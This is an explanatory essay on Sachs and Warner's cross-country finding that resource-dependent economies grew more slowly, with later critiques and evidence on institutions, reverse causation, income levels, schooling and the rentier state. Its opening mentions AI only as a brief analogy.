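# Sachs and Warner's resource curse finding and its use in debates about AI

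## What Sachs and Warner found, 1995 to 2001

Countries that exported many natural resources relative to the size of their economies around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades than countries that exported few. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, then at Harvard University, reported this pattern in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995). Their finding, which was about growth, became central evidence for the resource curse, the broader claim that natural resource wealth makes countries do worse in growth, institutions or democracy. By 2014 the paper had nearly 3,000 citations, according to James (2014), *The Resource Curse*. Since 2025 some writers on artificial intelligence have used the curse as an analogy, arguing that states and companies that get their income from AI would stop investing in people.

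Others had already suspected this. Alan Gelb and Richard Auty had written case studies of oil and mineral exporters that wasted their windfalls, and economic historians often contrasted seventeenth-century Spain, with its American silver, with the resource-poor Netherlands that overtook it. But nobody had compared growth across the whole world. The result also seemed odd, because resources add to a country's purchasing power, so one would expect more investment and faster growth.

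Sachs and Warner's first version used 1971 as its base year and measured growth to 1989. Sachs and Warner (1997) revised the paper under the same title, changed the period to 1970–1990, and added countries and checks. The revision's numbers are safer to use because Davis (2013), in *Replicating Sachs and Warner's Working Papers on the Resource Curse*, reproduced them exactly but could not replicate the 1995 paper, for which no data archive exists.

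### Growth regressions and the measure SXP

A growth regression is a statistical fit with one row of data per country. The outcome is a country's average yearly growth over some period, and the fit relates it to characteristics that might account for it, such as how rich the country was at the start. Sachs and Warner used a form that other growth economists had made standard:

(1/T) · ln( y(T) / y(0) ) = α₀ + α₁ · ln y(0) + α₂ · Z + ε

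Here y(0) is income at the start and y(T) is income T years later, so the left side is average growth per year. Income means real GDP per person of working age (15 to 64). Z stands for a list of country characteristics, and ε for whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Each coefficient α gives the difference in growth that goes with a one-unit difference in a characteristic, among countries that are alike in everything else on the list.

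The "everything else" consists of control variables. If resource exporters also tended to close their borders to trade, then without a control for trade policy, the coefficient on resources would include the harm that closed borders did to growth. Researchers can only control for what has been measured, and even a well-controlled coefficient remains a correlation.

A t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary by chance. Economists usually call a result significant when the t-statistic is above 2 or below −2, because values that far from zero would be rare if the true coefficient were zero.

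SXP, the characteristic of interest, is a country's exports of primary products (farm goods, minerals and fuels) in 1970 divided by its national output. Singapore re-exports other countries' raw materials, so Sachs and Warner used its net exports. They also added gold and raw diamonds to South Africa's exports, because its published statistics left them out. In the average country, primary exports were worth 16 percent of output (an SXP of 0.16).

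This measures resource dependence, the weight of resources in an economy. Resource abundance is how much resource wealth a country has, usually counted per person, and a country can have plenty of one and little of the other. Sachs and Warner (2001), in *The curse of natural resources*, note that Canada has more natural resources per person than Zambia, but resource production made up less than a tenth of Canada's economy and more than half of Zambia's. They thought the share of the economy was the better measure for studying whether resources crowd out other activity, but they confusingly call it "abundance". James calls the same quantity dependence. Shahbaz, Destek and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical note on comparison between resource abundance and resource dependence*, measure abundance as resource rents per person and dependence as resource rents as a share of GDP. A resource rent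 is the income a resource brings in beyond what it costs to extract.

### The estimates

The main results of the 1997 revision come from five regressions, each with one more control than the last.

| Controls | Coefficient on SXP | t-statistic | Share of variation explained (adjusted R²) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial income | −9.43 | −4.75 | 0.20 | 87 |
| + openness to trade | −6.96 | −4.55 | 0.55 | 87 |
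| + investment | −7.29 | −5.57 | 0.67 | 87 |
| + rule of law | −10.57 | −7.01 | 0.72 | 71 |
| + terms of trade | −10.26 | −6.89 | 0.73 | 71 |

Openness is the fraction of years from 1965 to 1989 in which a country kept tariffs and quotas reasonably low, had no large black market in currency, was not socialist and did not put its exports under extreme state control. Rule of law is a score from 0 to 6 as of 1982, based on ratings by a commercial risk-assessment firm. The terms of trade are export prices relative to import prices. Controlling for their change accounts for the possibility that resource exporters simply suffered from falling commodity prices.

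The coefficient stays negative and significant throughout. The step that changes it from −7.29 to −10.57 adds a new control but also drops sixteen countries, so the table alone does not separate the effect of the control from that of the smaller sample.

The coefficient of −9.43 is the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, between a country whose primary exports equal its entire output and one with no primary exports. A more realistic comparison uses one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries spread around the average, which is also 0.16 for SXP. A country one standard deviation more dependent on primary exports than another grew 1.51 percentage points a year less (−9.43 × 0.16 = −1.51). Over twenty years, that difference compounds to an income about a quarter lower.

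The smallest estimate in the 1997 paper, −3.89, implies growth 0.62 percentage points a year slower and income roughly 12 percent lower after twenty years. It comes from a regression on the 1970s alone, which Sachs and Warner ran because commodity prices soared in that decade and collapsed in the next. The negative coefficient in the boom years supported their finding (for the 1980s they got −6.15). Sachs and Warner (1998), *The Big Push, Natural Resource Booms and Growth*, adds life expectancy, tropical climate, government saving and access to the sea to the regression, which reduces the effect further. With a coefficient of −3.26 and a standard deviation of 0.12, growth is 0.39 points a year slower and income about 7 percent lower after twenty years. Across the same two economists' estimates, from much the same data, the sign of the effect is far more consistent than its size, which varies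 almost fourfold.

These results depend partly on which countries are in the sample. Sachs and Warner dropped Chad, Gabon, Guyana and Malaysia from the five regressions after a standard diagnostic marked them as both far from the fitted line and unusually influential on it. With the four included, the coefficients range from −6.0 to −8.5, and the t-statistics still exceed 4 in absolute value. Leaving out Malaysia is awkward because, of the 23 developing countries in the top quarter for SXP, only Malaysia and Mauritius sustained growth of 2 percent per person a year from 1970 to 1989. Sachs and Warner discuss both cases and attribute the growth to manufactured exports, encouraged by duty-free zones.

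The sample also leaves out several oil exporters that lacked GDP figures for 1970 or 1990. The text names eight, including Libya, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and a table gives growth rates for seven of them. Oman grew fastest, at 0.69 percent a year, while Qatar shrank by 7.70 percent a year in the 1980s. Including such countries would most likely have strengthened the association. The oil states that remained in the sample do not drive it. Without the eleven significant oil exporters, the coefficient in the fullest regression is −9.59, across 60 countries.

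Sachs and Warner also replaced SXP with other measures: mineral production as a share of output, primary goods as a share of all exports, and land area per person. Each had a significant negative coefficient. They then added SXP, openness and the terms of trade to the growth equations of four well-known earlier studies, including Robert Barro's of 1991, and got coefficients on SXP between −6.63 and −9.17. Davis confirmed that the finding does not depend on the choice of resource measure, but reported that it is sensitive to the estimation technique.

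### Dutch disease

Sachs and Warner preferred an explanation called Dutch disease, named after a decline in Dutch export industries that people blamed on the discovery of natural gas there. Their model has three sectors: natural resources, manufacturing, and goods and services that do not cross borders, such as building work or haircuts.

When resource income makes a country richer, people spend part of the extra money on things that have to be produced at home, which raises prices and wages in this non-traded sector. Manufacturers then pay more for labor and local inputs, but they can't pass the cost on because the world market sets their prices. Their profits fall, and workers and capital move out of manufacturing. This can happen even if the oil field hires no one, because the extra spending is what draws them away.

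A country that sells oil and buys its machinery abroad may be making sensible use of what it has, and Sachs and Warner accept that the shrinking of manufacturing does no harm under ordinary competitive conditions. Their case for harm depends on a further assumption, taken from a model by Kiminori Matsuyama, that people learn by manufacturing and that what they learn spreads beyond the firm that employs them. No firm earns anything from that spillover, so no firm counts it as a loss when factories close. With less manufacturing there is less learning, so after the boom's initial jump in national income, the economy grows more slowly year after year. Its income can end up below that of an otherwise identical country that never found any resources.

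Sachs and Warner set aside the most familiar complaint about oil states, that governments waste the money, because waste leaves a country with a lower income than it could have had but does not by itself make it grow more slowly than others. The learning assumption would explain slower growth, but the evidence that manufacturing has larger spillovers than other work was, in their words, "somewhat speculative".

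They could test some of the model's predictions. If resources hold back the rest of the economy, growth outside the resource sector should also be slower in resource-dependent countries, and it was. In the regression for growth in manufacturing and services, the coefficient on SXP is −5.92 (absolute t-statistic 3.45). The regression covers only 52 countries and leaves out construction and utilities. The coefficient is little more than half the −10.57 from the similar regression for the whole economy, though differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. (Warner returned to growth outside the resource sector in 2015, in *Natural Resource Booms in the Modern Era*.) Resource-dependent countries also raised the share of manufactures in their exports more slowly between 1970 and 1989, and they already had more services relative to manufacturing in 1970.

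In their 2001 paper, Sachs and Warner also found that resource-dependent countries had higher prices. They measured each country's price level as the ratio of its GDP at local prices, converted into dollars, to its GDP at average international prices. Because richer countries are generally more expensive, Sachs and Warner controlled for income from sources other than natural resources. In a regression of the logarithm of the price level across 99 countries in 1979, the coefficient on resource dependence was 0.69, with a t-statistic of 3.5. A country whose resource exports were ten percentage points higher as a share of GDP therefore had prices about 7 percent higher. The association held in every year from 1970 to 1980.

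High costs should hurt exporters, and growth in manufactured exports did contribute much less to GDP growth in resource-dependent countries over the twenty years. This fits the model, but there are other possible explanations. Sachs and Warner mention that governments with oil to sell may not have bothered to promote other exports.

Sachs and Warner also report that in Trinidad and Tobago, an index of production workers' earnings that started at 100 in 1977 had reached 1,048 in the oil sector by 1996, but only 398 in assembly industries. This doesn't fit well with the simple version of their argument, in which resource money raises wages everywhere, because the two should then have moved together. They suggest that where such a premium extends to jobs that entrepreneurs might take, it tempts them to put their effort into getting into the oil business instead of starting other firms. That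 would be a different kind of crowding out, and they offer no cross-country test of it.

### Institutions, saving and schooling

Many people first look to politics to explain a resource curse. Governments usually collect most of the resource rents, which may encourage corruption, lead factions to fight over the money, or give rulers less reason to build roads and courts. Sachs and Warner found some support for this explanation. Countries with a higher SXP scored worse on all five institutional indices they tested, which covered corruption, bureaucratic quality, rule of law, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government would repudiate its contracts. The five results are not independent, however. The scores for rule of law and bureaucratic quality, for example, are nearly the same variable, with a correlation of 0.98.

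The effect of SXP on growth through institutions was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in SXP is associated with a rule-of-law score 0.88 points lower. In the growth regression, each point of that score corresponds to 0.40 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.08 in the logarithm of GDP over twenty years. Multiplying −0.88 by 0.08 gives −0.07, or a GDP about 7 percent lower at the end of the period. The same calculation with the direct coefficient of −10.26 gives a GDP about 28 percent lower. A similar calculation for trade policy gives an effect of only 1.4 percent.

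Sachs and Warner took this as tentative support for Dutch disease. It is only tentative because the direct effect is whatever remains after accounting for the measured channels, so it includes every channel they measured badly or not at all. Sachs and Warner point out that errors in an index of institutions push its estimated effect toward zero. Davis later found that the institutional results were not robust to the choice of countries.

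They found no significant link between dependence and saving, investment or schooling. The schooling result is particularly interesting because the 1997 paper sketches a theory in which resource dependence reduces schooling. The theory assumes that education is useful only in manufacturing and that well-taught students become better teachers. Young people in a resource-poor country expect factory jobs, so they study, and each generation becomes more skilled than the last. In a resource-rich country they expect to work in local services, where schooling wouldn't help them, so each generation skips it.

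Sachs and Warner found no clear evidence that resource exports slowed gains in schooling. They tested this using the change in average years of education among people over 15 in 90 countries between 1970 and 1990. The coefficient on SXP is −0.95, with a t-statistic of −1.05. A one-standard-deviation increase in SXP is therefore associated with about 0.15 fewer years of schooling gained over the two decades, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Excluding Bahrain, Korea and Kuwait as outliers did not change the result. However, years of schooling don't measure what pupils learned or what governments spent on them. In 2001 Sachs and Warner still listed education among the things that resources might crowd out, and the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason favored it as the link between resources and slow growth.

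### Hidden causes

In their 2001 paper, Sachs and Warner address a more basic worry, that resources don't affect growth at all. Suppose some lasting feature of countries, such as geography, determines how fast they grow, and resources are distributed at random. After a century, the countries with good geography are rich, and resources make up a small share of their large economies. The others are still poor, and resources make up a larger share because little else has grown. Comparing growth with resource shares would then show a "curse" that geography alone produced. The worry arises because SXP has GDP in its denominator, a point that critics pressed from 2006 on.

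Sachs and Warner ran two tests for a hidden cause of slow growth in resource-rich countries. A lasting cause should already have slowed growth in the 1960s, so in one test they added growth in that decade as a control. It had almost no predictive power (a coefficient of 0.02), and the coefficient on resources was still −9.9. This counts against a hidden cause, although ten years of growth is a noisy proxy for one.

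For the second test they controlled for geography directly, using the share of land near the coast, the distance to a major port, the share of land in the tropics and a 1966 malaria index. The coefficient on resources shrank from −0.05 to −0.03. These regressions measure exports in percentage points of GDP, so the figures correspond to −5 and −3 on the earlier scale. The smaller coefficient is still significant, though its t-statistic fell from 4.91 to 2.57 in absolute value, and Sachs and Warner concluded that geography does not explain the curse away. That conclusion is fair for these four variables, but they are rough measures and still removed about two fifths of the coefficient, so better ones might have removed more.

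By then Sachs and Warner were calling the evidence "not bulletproof" but "quite strong". They had been more guarded in 1997, when they called their results suggestive and "far from definitive" and warned that it would be a mistake for countries to subsidize or protect other industries on the strength of these regressions. The costs of such policies could easily exceed the gain from moving out of resources, and open trade seemed to them a simpler way to raise growth. They also distinguished growth from welfare. A country with oil may grow slowly and still consume more than it could have without the oil, and a policy that speeds up its growth may leave its people with less to spend.

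## Critiques and replies, 2006 to 2010

Sachs and Warner had asked whether resource wealth damages a country's institutions, and they found that this explained little of the slow growth. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik wanted to explain why some resource-rich countries, such as Nigeria, do badly while others, such as Norway, do well. Using Sachs and Warner's own data, their paper *Institutions and the resource curse* (2005), published in the *Economic Journal* in 2006, argued that the effect of resource wealth depends on the quality of a country's institutions. Even if oil leaves the courts and the civil service unchanged, it can do harm where they are bad and good where they are sound.

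### Producing and grabbing

In Mehlum and colleagues' model, each entrepreneur is either a producer, who runs a business, or a grabber, who tries to get hold of resource rents, for instance through corruption or looting. Producers can receive some of the rent too, and λ is the amount a producer gets for every dollar a grabber gets. Good institutions mean a high λ. Grabbers take all the rent when λ is 0, but when it is 1 a producer gets as much as a grabber, so nobody gains by giving up a business.

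An entrepreneur turns to grabbing when the extra rent is worth more than the profit of the business. Everyone keeps producing as long as λ is at least

λ* = R / (R + N · π)

where R is the total resource rent, N is the number of entrepreneurs, and π is the profit of each business when all of them produce. If the rent is as large as all business profits together, λ has to be at least 0.5. If the rent is three times as large, λ has to be at least 0.75. So a country with more resources needs better institutions to avoid grabbing.

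Below the threshold, extra rent makes the whole country poorer. In simpler models, people waste effort worth as much as the new rent, so national income doesn't change. In this model, businesses also depend on one another for customers. When one entrepreneur leaves production to grab rent, demand falls and the remaining businesses earn less, which makes grabbing more tempting for the next entrepreneur. As a result, the lost output exceeds the new rent.

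Mehlum and colleagues then reran the growth regression for 87 countries from 1965 to 1990 with one new term, SXP multiplied by an index of institutional quality. The index runs from 0 to 1 and averages the same five kinds of rating that Sachs and Warner had examined. The new term lets the coefficient on SXP differ between countries:

coefficient on SXP = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The t-statistic on the new term is 2.40. For Nigeria, with an index of 0.31, the coefficient on SXP is −9.6, close to Sachs and Warner's first estimate for all countries. For Norway, with an index of 0.96, it is slightly positive. The coefficient reaches zero at an index of 0.93, and by the paper's count 15 of the 87 countries were above that level.

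All fifteen were rich countries, namely Japan, Australia, New Zealand and others in western Europe and North America. The regression controls for initial income, but it doesn't test whether being rich protects a country the way good institutions are supposed to. None of the fifteen depended heavily on resources (the highest SXP was New Zealand's 0.18), so the data contain no country with both extreme dependence and excellent institutions. Botswana, one of the paper's main success stories, scores only 0.70 for institutional quality. Mehlum and colleagues put diamonds at forty percent of its GDP, but its SXP is just 0.05, so it can hardly be driving their result.

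The threshold also varies widely between versions of the regression. With mineral production in place of SXP, it is 0.60, and Botswana is above it. An appendix uses Sachs and Warner's 1997 data, including their rule-of-law score from 0 to 6. The coefficient on SXP is then −16.36 + 1.96 × the score, which is still −4.6 at the maximum score of 6. Mehlum and colleagues present this as confirmation. It does confirm that the association is weaker where institutions are better, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that good enough institutions remove the curse entirely. Without the African countries, the t-statistic on the new term drops to 1.84, just short of significance.

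### Dependence as a symptom

Mehlum and colleagues still treated resource dependence as a cause of slow growth, at least in badly run countries. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte thought the causation ran the other way. In *The resource curse hype* (2007), Bulte wrote that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and remain dependent on commodity exports. There would then be no paradox to explain. Brunnschweiler and Bulte called the curse "a red herring" in their 2006 working paper, *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised*, but wrote only that it "may be" one in the 2008 journal version.

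To separate the effect of resource dependence on growth from the effect of growth on dependence, they used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Researchers first use it to predict each country's dependence, then relate growth to the predicted figure instead of the actual one. If the instrument is sound, slow growth cannot have influenced the prediction, so any remaining link must run from dependence to growth.

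An instrument works only if it predicts the suspected cause reasonably well and affects the outcome only through that cause. Researchers can check the first condition, but the second is mostly a matter of argument.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte used a country's openness to trade in earlier decades and whether it had a presidential system as instruments for resource dependence. Dependence predicted this way had no significant effect on growth. They also included a measure of resource abundance, the World Bank's estimates of the value of oil, gas and minerals in the ground per person. Countries with more of this subsoil wealth grew faster, and countries with more resource wealth had better institutions. *Cursing the Blessings?* (Brunnschweiler 2008) likewise found that abundance went with faster growth, most strongly for subsoil wealth, and found no sign that abundance harmed growth through institutions.

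Past openness is a questionable instrument for resource dependence. In Sachs and Warner's regressions, openness was one of the strongest predictors of growth, and countries that were open in the 1950s may well have been open later. If openness raises growth other than through dependence, the estimated effect of dependence can include growth that openness produced.

### Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke's reply

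Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, raised this objection and several others. The most damaging concerns the wealth data. Nobody trades whole national oil reserves, so the World Bank had to calculate their value from expected future rents. For its 2000 figures, it assumed that every resource in every country would last another 20 years, that rents would grow by 3 percent a year, and that the discount rate was 4 percent, which makes a country's subsoil wealth 18.3 times its current resource rents. The median remaining life was actually 17 years for oil and 122 for hard coal. (The 1994 figures used the 20-year assumption only where data on reserves were missing.) The Bank also based its estimates of how extraction costs rise on oil fields in Malaysia and applied them to every mineral in every country.

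Brunnschweiler and Bulte's measure of resource abundance is meant to capture what lies in the ground, but it mostly reflects how much a country is currently extracting. A country that grows quickly and is well run may extract more, and so look resource-rich because of its growth. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had tried to remove this kind of reverse causation from resource dependence, but their measure of abundance reintroduced it.

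They had also mistakenly used GDP in current dollars, which counted inflation as growth. From 1970 to 2000, growth averaged 5.8 percent a year in current dollars and 1.5 percent in constant dollars. Correcting this error alone did not restore the resource curse finding, since the coefficient on resource dependence stayed positive and statistically insignificant.

Their instruments were also weak, meaning they predicted dependence poorly. Weak instruments make estimates imprecise and bias them toward those of an ordinary regression, so an insignificant result is little evidence against an effect. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke therefore predicted dependence with an index of 35 minerals in the ground in 1970, because whether a country has minerals under it is largely luck. A researcher named Norman had built the index by adding the reserves known in 2002 to everything extracted since 1970. Van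 der Ploeg and Poelhekke also let openness, investment, schooling and population growth affect growth directly.

In the resulting estimates, a country one standard deviation more dependent on resources than another grew 0.24 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error was larger than the coefficient. Subsoil wealth had no significant effect either, so the estimates showed neither a resource curse nor the blessing that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had reported.

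Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke thought an average effect near zero could hide harm caused by volatility. World prices for oil and metals fluctuate widely, and so do the economies that depend on exporting them. Sachs and Warner had listed volatility as a possible explanation in 1997, but noted that nobody knew precisely how large its effect was. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke jointly estimated three equations, for resource dependence, growth, and the unpredictable variation in a country's yearly growth.

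For a country of average volatility, a one-standard-deviation increase in dependence on minerals and fuels raised growth by 0.43 percentage points a year directly and lowered it by 0.7 points through volatility. The two effects cancel when the standard deviation of unpredicted growth is 2.45 percent. Only 20 of the 68 countries were below that level, and most of them were rich. Bolivia and Norway both had mineral and fuel exports of about 15 percent of GDP, but by this estimate the exports reduced growth in Bolivia and not in Norway.

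That dividing line is uncertain. The direct effect of 0.43 points is not statistically significant, and the test for weak instruments gives 4.7, where economists usually want at least 10. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also ran a version that measures dependence in 1970 instead of averaging it from 1970 to 2003, which reduces the risk of reverse causation. With its coefficients, the same formula puts the dividing line at about 7.6 percent, nearly twice the average country's volatility, so most countries would gain from resources. In both versions, dependence raises volatility and volatility lowers growth, but whether this harm outweighs the direct benefit depends on the version.

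### Income levels instead of growth rates

All of these studies measured growth from around 1970 on. Alexeev and Conrad (2009), in *The Elusive Curse of Oil*, considered this a poor test because many oil countries had already done much of their growing. Alexeev's later slides, *The Oil Curse*, date the start of commercial extraction to 1908 in Iran, 1917 in Venezuela and 1938 in Kuwait. By 1960 Venezuela had a higher income per person than Britain. A regression that starts in 1970 leaves out those gains and includes only the slower growth that followed.

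A country's income level reflects all of its past growth, so Alexeev and Conrad related income per person in 2000 to oil wealth. They controlled for latitude, European population, and location in Latin America or East Asia. Across 118 countries, the coefficient on the logarithm of oil output per person was 0.096, with a standard error of 0.023, so a country with twice another's oil output per person had an income about 7 percent higher. Mining output had nearly the same coefficient, 0.094.

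Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, reproduced these results almost exactly, then extended them with data to 2020. They also used Alexeev and Conrad's data to estimate oil's effect on growth. Oil output per person had no significant effect, while oil as a share of GDP had a negative one. They note that the negative effect may arise simply because GDP is in the denominator.

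Still, oil output in 2000 is a flow, like the World Bank's "wealth", and it depends on how well a country has managed to find and extract its oil. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke count Alexeev and Conrad among those who seem to have confused abundance with rents. GDP also includes the oil itself, so oil can raise a country's GDP even if its factories close. Alexeev and Conrad's result is strong evidence against the idea that oil makes countries poorer overall, but weaker evidence that it leaves the rest of the economy unharmed.

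Their test of institutions is more convincing. Earlier researchers had often found that oil countries had worse institutions than other countries with the same GDP. In 1970 income per person was $41,357 in Kuwait and $12,115 in France, but in 1998 Kuwait scored 1.16 on an index of the rule of law and France scored 1.44. Since richer countries usually have better institutions, a regression that controls for GDP predicts a higher score for Kuwait than for France, and attributes the shortfall to oil. But Kuwait was that rich only because of its oil. It would be fairer to compare Kuwait with countries that have the income it would have had without oil.

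Alexeev and Conrad approximated that income by predicting each country's 1970 GDP from latitude and their regional variables. When they regressed the rule of law on oil output per person and controlled for actual 1970 GDP, the coefficient on oil was −0.068, which is significant. With predicted GDP it shrank to −0.012. The standard error hardly changed (0.026 and 0.027), so the effect lost significance mainly because the coefficient shrank. With a standard error of that size, a moderate negative effect still can't be ruled out.

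They also tested whether oil raises income levels more where institutions are strong, as Mehlum and colleagues' findings on growth rates would suggest, and found the opposite. The coefficient on oil output per person multiplied by the rule of law was −0.065, with a standard error of 0.017, so oil was associated with a larger percentage gain in income where the rule of law was weaker. One possible reason is that the same amount of oil adds proportionally more to a poor economy than to a rich one.

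### A flat oil sector

Oil can lower a country's measured growth rate without harming the rest of its economy. Suppose two economies each have non-oil output of 100, which grows by 3 percent a year, and one of them also produces oil worth 50 every year. In the first year, total output grows by 3 percent in the economy without oil and by 2 percent in the economy with it.

| | Without oil | With oil |
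|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 100 | 150 |
| Output after 10 years | 134 | 184 |
| Output after 20 years | 181 | 231 |
| Average growth per year | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The oil economy grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than its neighbor, yet it is richer in all 20 years, and its other industries do equally well. Davis, who replicated Sachs and Warner's regressions, calls this "resource drag". *The Economist* made the same point in an article about an imaginary platinum deposit. The Colorado School of Mines, where Davis worked, excerpted the article on its website.

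Resource drag accounts for only part of Sachs and Warner's result. If the oil economy exports all its oil, its resource exports start at a third of its output. A growth gap of 0.8 points then corresponds to a coefficient of about −2.4, while Sachs and Warner's first estimate was −9.43. Even if the oil had run out by year 20, the coefficient would be only about −6.

Sachs and Warner had also partly answered this objection before critics pressed it. In the example, the two economies grow at the same rate outside the oil sector, so a regression on non-oil growth should show no effect of oil. But Sachs and Warner had found that resource-rich economies grew more slowly in manufacturing and services too. Their regression still measured resources as a share of national output, however, so this finding does not answer Brunnschweiler and Bulte's argument about reverse causation.

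## Later evidence on growth, schooling and democracy

Brückner and colleagues found no significant effect of resource income on growth in either of two longer periods. They reproduced the regressions of Sachs and Warner's 1997 paper, then tested whether various measures of oil, mining and other resource income predicted growth from 1970 to 2011 or from 1970 to 2020. These tests changed the resource measures as well as the period, however. Sachs and Warner's measure, SXP, is based on exports in 1970, whereas measures such as oil output per person date from around 2000, so a country that had used up its resources by then counts as resource-poor.

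Oil-rich countries still had higher incomes. In 2020, twice as much oil output per person was associated with about 8 percent higher income, slightly more than Alexeev and Conrad had found for 2000. The result is weaker for total resource rents, which include gas, coal, minerals and forests as well as oil. Countries with higher total rents had significantly higher incomes in 2011 but not in 2020. Brückner and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to a change in which countries had data.

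Their explanation of the income gain is less convincing. They attribute the gain to state ownership, using the socialist origins of some countries' legal systems as an instrument for it. They estimate that moving from the bottom to the top of the state ownership index would multiply a country's income more than fiftyfold, or six- to tenfold if they also control for the rule of law. Without the instrument, the estimated effect of state ownership was negative and statistically insignificant.

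They also describe resources as good for the poor, but the evidence is thin. In 2000, resource-rich countries had fewer people living on less than $1.25 a day. With the newer poverty line of $2.15, the sample for that year falls from about 80 countries to about 35, and the effect is no longer significant.

### Growth outside the resource sector

In *Natural Resource Booms in the Modern Era*, a 2015 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Andrew Warner studied 18 countries with resource booms, most of them after 2000. On average, the resource sector grew from 15 to 30 percent of the economy. Warner excluded that sector from his growth measure because total output rises in a resource boom almost by definition. He compared per-person growth in the rest of each economy with growth in the years before the boom, leaving out of the comparison periods any earlier booms, civil wars and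 socialist planning.

Growth in the rest of the economy was slower during the boom in eleven countries and faster in seven. The only statistically significant change was a slowdown in Bolivia. Average investment rose from 22 to 27 percent of GDP in the 16 countries with data, so Warner concluded that the investments had brought low returns.

This evidence suggests that booms did not help other industries much, but it does not show that they harmed them. An eleven-to-seven split could easily be chance, and with only about ten years of boom per country, only a large change in growth would be statistically significant. Other industries can also expand while their output per person falls. In the United Arab Emirates, the non-oil economy grew by 5.8 percent a year from 2002 to 2011, but migration helped the workforce grow by 9.5 percent a year, so output per worker fell. Warner found clearer signs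 of harm in the former Soviet Union, where the non-resource economies of all the resource-rich countries except Azerbaijan grew significantly more slowly than those of resource-poor countries.

Resources can make a country richer without speeding up growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose a country's total output is 100, and its resource sector grows from 15 to 30 percent of the economy, as in Warner's average country, while other output stays at 85. Total output then rises to about 121. Brückner and colleagues' method would show a gain of about 21 percent, while Warner's would show none.

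The extra income from resources may not last. Warner could follow five countries through the oil boom of the 1970s. Their non-oil output per person surged during the boom, but within 17 years it had fallen back to its starting level.

### Before and after extraction

To get around unmeasured differences between countries, Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, compared the same countries before and after they became resource-rich. The 17 countries include Algeria, Nigeria, Malaysia and Norway. Sixteen of them produced less than one barrel of oil, or the equivalent in gas, per person in 1950 and later more than ten a year. The other is Botswana, which became rich in diamonds. The control group consists of countries that stayed resource-poor throughout. The regression is

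outcome = δ · after + country effect + region-and-year effect + ε

"After" is 1 for a newly resource-rich country from the year its production took off, and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for a country's lasting features, such as its geography or colonial history. The region-and-year effect accounts for events that hit a whole region at once. δ is then the amount by which newly resource-rich countries changed more than others in their region.

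The method would give misleading results if countries found oil because they were already developing. Smith argues that better technology and rising world demand led to most of the discoveries. A country's income, schooling and level of democracy around 1950 did not predict whether it would find oil, though countries with larger populations were more likely to find it.

| Outcome | Change after production took off | Newly resource-rich countries with data |
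|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | +36% | 17 |
| GDP per person without oil and gas | −17% | 10 |
| Average schooling | +0.89 years | 9 |
| Infant mortality | −1.1 percentage points | 12 |
| Democracy score (maximum 10) | −1.4 points | 9 |

The last three rows leave out the group's five rich countries: Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway. The income gain came entirely from the other twelve. Incomes rose relative to those of other countries for about ten years and then leveled off, with no clear decline up to 30 years after production began. A growth regression that started after the rise would miss the gain, as Alexeev and Conrad had suspected.

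The average conceals large differences between countries. Smith also compared individual countries with weighted mixes of resource-poor countries from the same region, chosen to match each country's income before extraction. Nigeria, which Mehlum, Moene and Torvik had used as an example of failure, did much better than its comparison mix. Algeria and Yemen did worse than theirs, and Libya lost everything it had gained.

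The schooling result is fairly solid. Schooling showed no unusual trend before extraction, and the gain grew to about 1.2 years by the end of the period. The result for poorer countries conflicts with Sachs and Warner's theory that resources reduce schooling, although schooling data are missing for Nigeria, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The evidence on infant mortality is weaker because the relative decline began before extraction did.

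The fall in non-oil output is also uncertain. The estimate comes from ten countries, and Smith warns that a downward trend may already have begun. If the fall is real, it is worse than what Warner found, because other industries would have shrunk relative to those elsewhere. Smith also finds that investment rose after discoveries, and suspects that most of the extra money went back into oil and gas.

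Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, found that oil raised GDP per person, and found no significant harm to other industries. Known oil reserves depend on how hard people have looked. Where oil may lie under a national border, 95 percent more exploratory drilling takes place on the side with better institutions, according to research that Cassidy cites. Cassidy therefore used sedimentary basins, areas of sunken crust filled with sediment, as an instrument for oil production from 1966 to 2008, because oil can form only in these basins and governments cannot influence where they are.

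Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 percent of the papers reported that resources reduced growth, 40 percent found no effect, and 20 percent found that resources increased it. After adjusting for differences in method and for publication bias (some results get published more readily than others), they concluded that overall support for a resource curse on growth was weak.

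An earlier version of the review, which covered fewer studies, found that three choices did most to explain the disagreements: whether researchers let the effect vary with institutions, whether they distinguished between types of resources, and whether they controlled for investment. If resources slow growth by discouraging investment, controlling for investment hides that part of the effect. The 43 studies are not independent tests, since many reuse the same countries and decades.

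### The rentier state

The political resource curse is a separate claim, and it could hold even in a country that oil makes richer. It is based on the idea of the rentier state, which gets its income mainly from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. Hossein Mahdavy wrote an early study of such states in 1970, largely about Iran.

A government that depends on taxes needs people to work, report their income and pay what they owe. People can resist or evade taxes, so the government may have to offer them a say in how it spends the money. A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand an account of its spending. It can also use the revenue to reward supporters.

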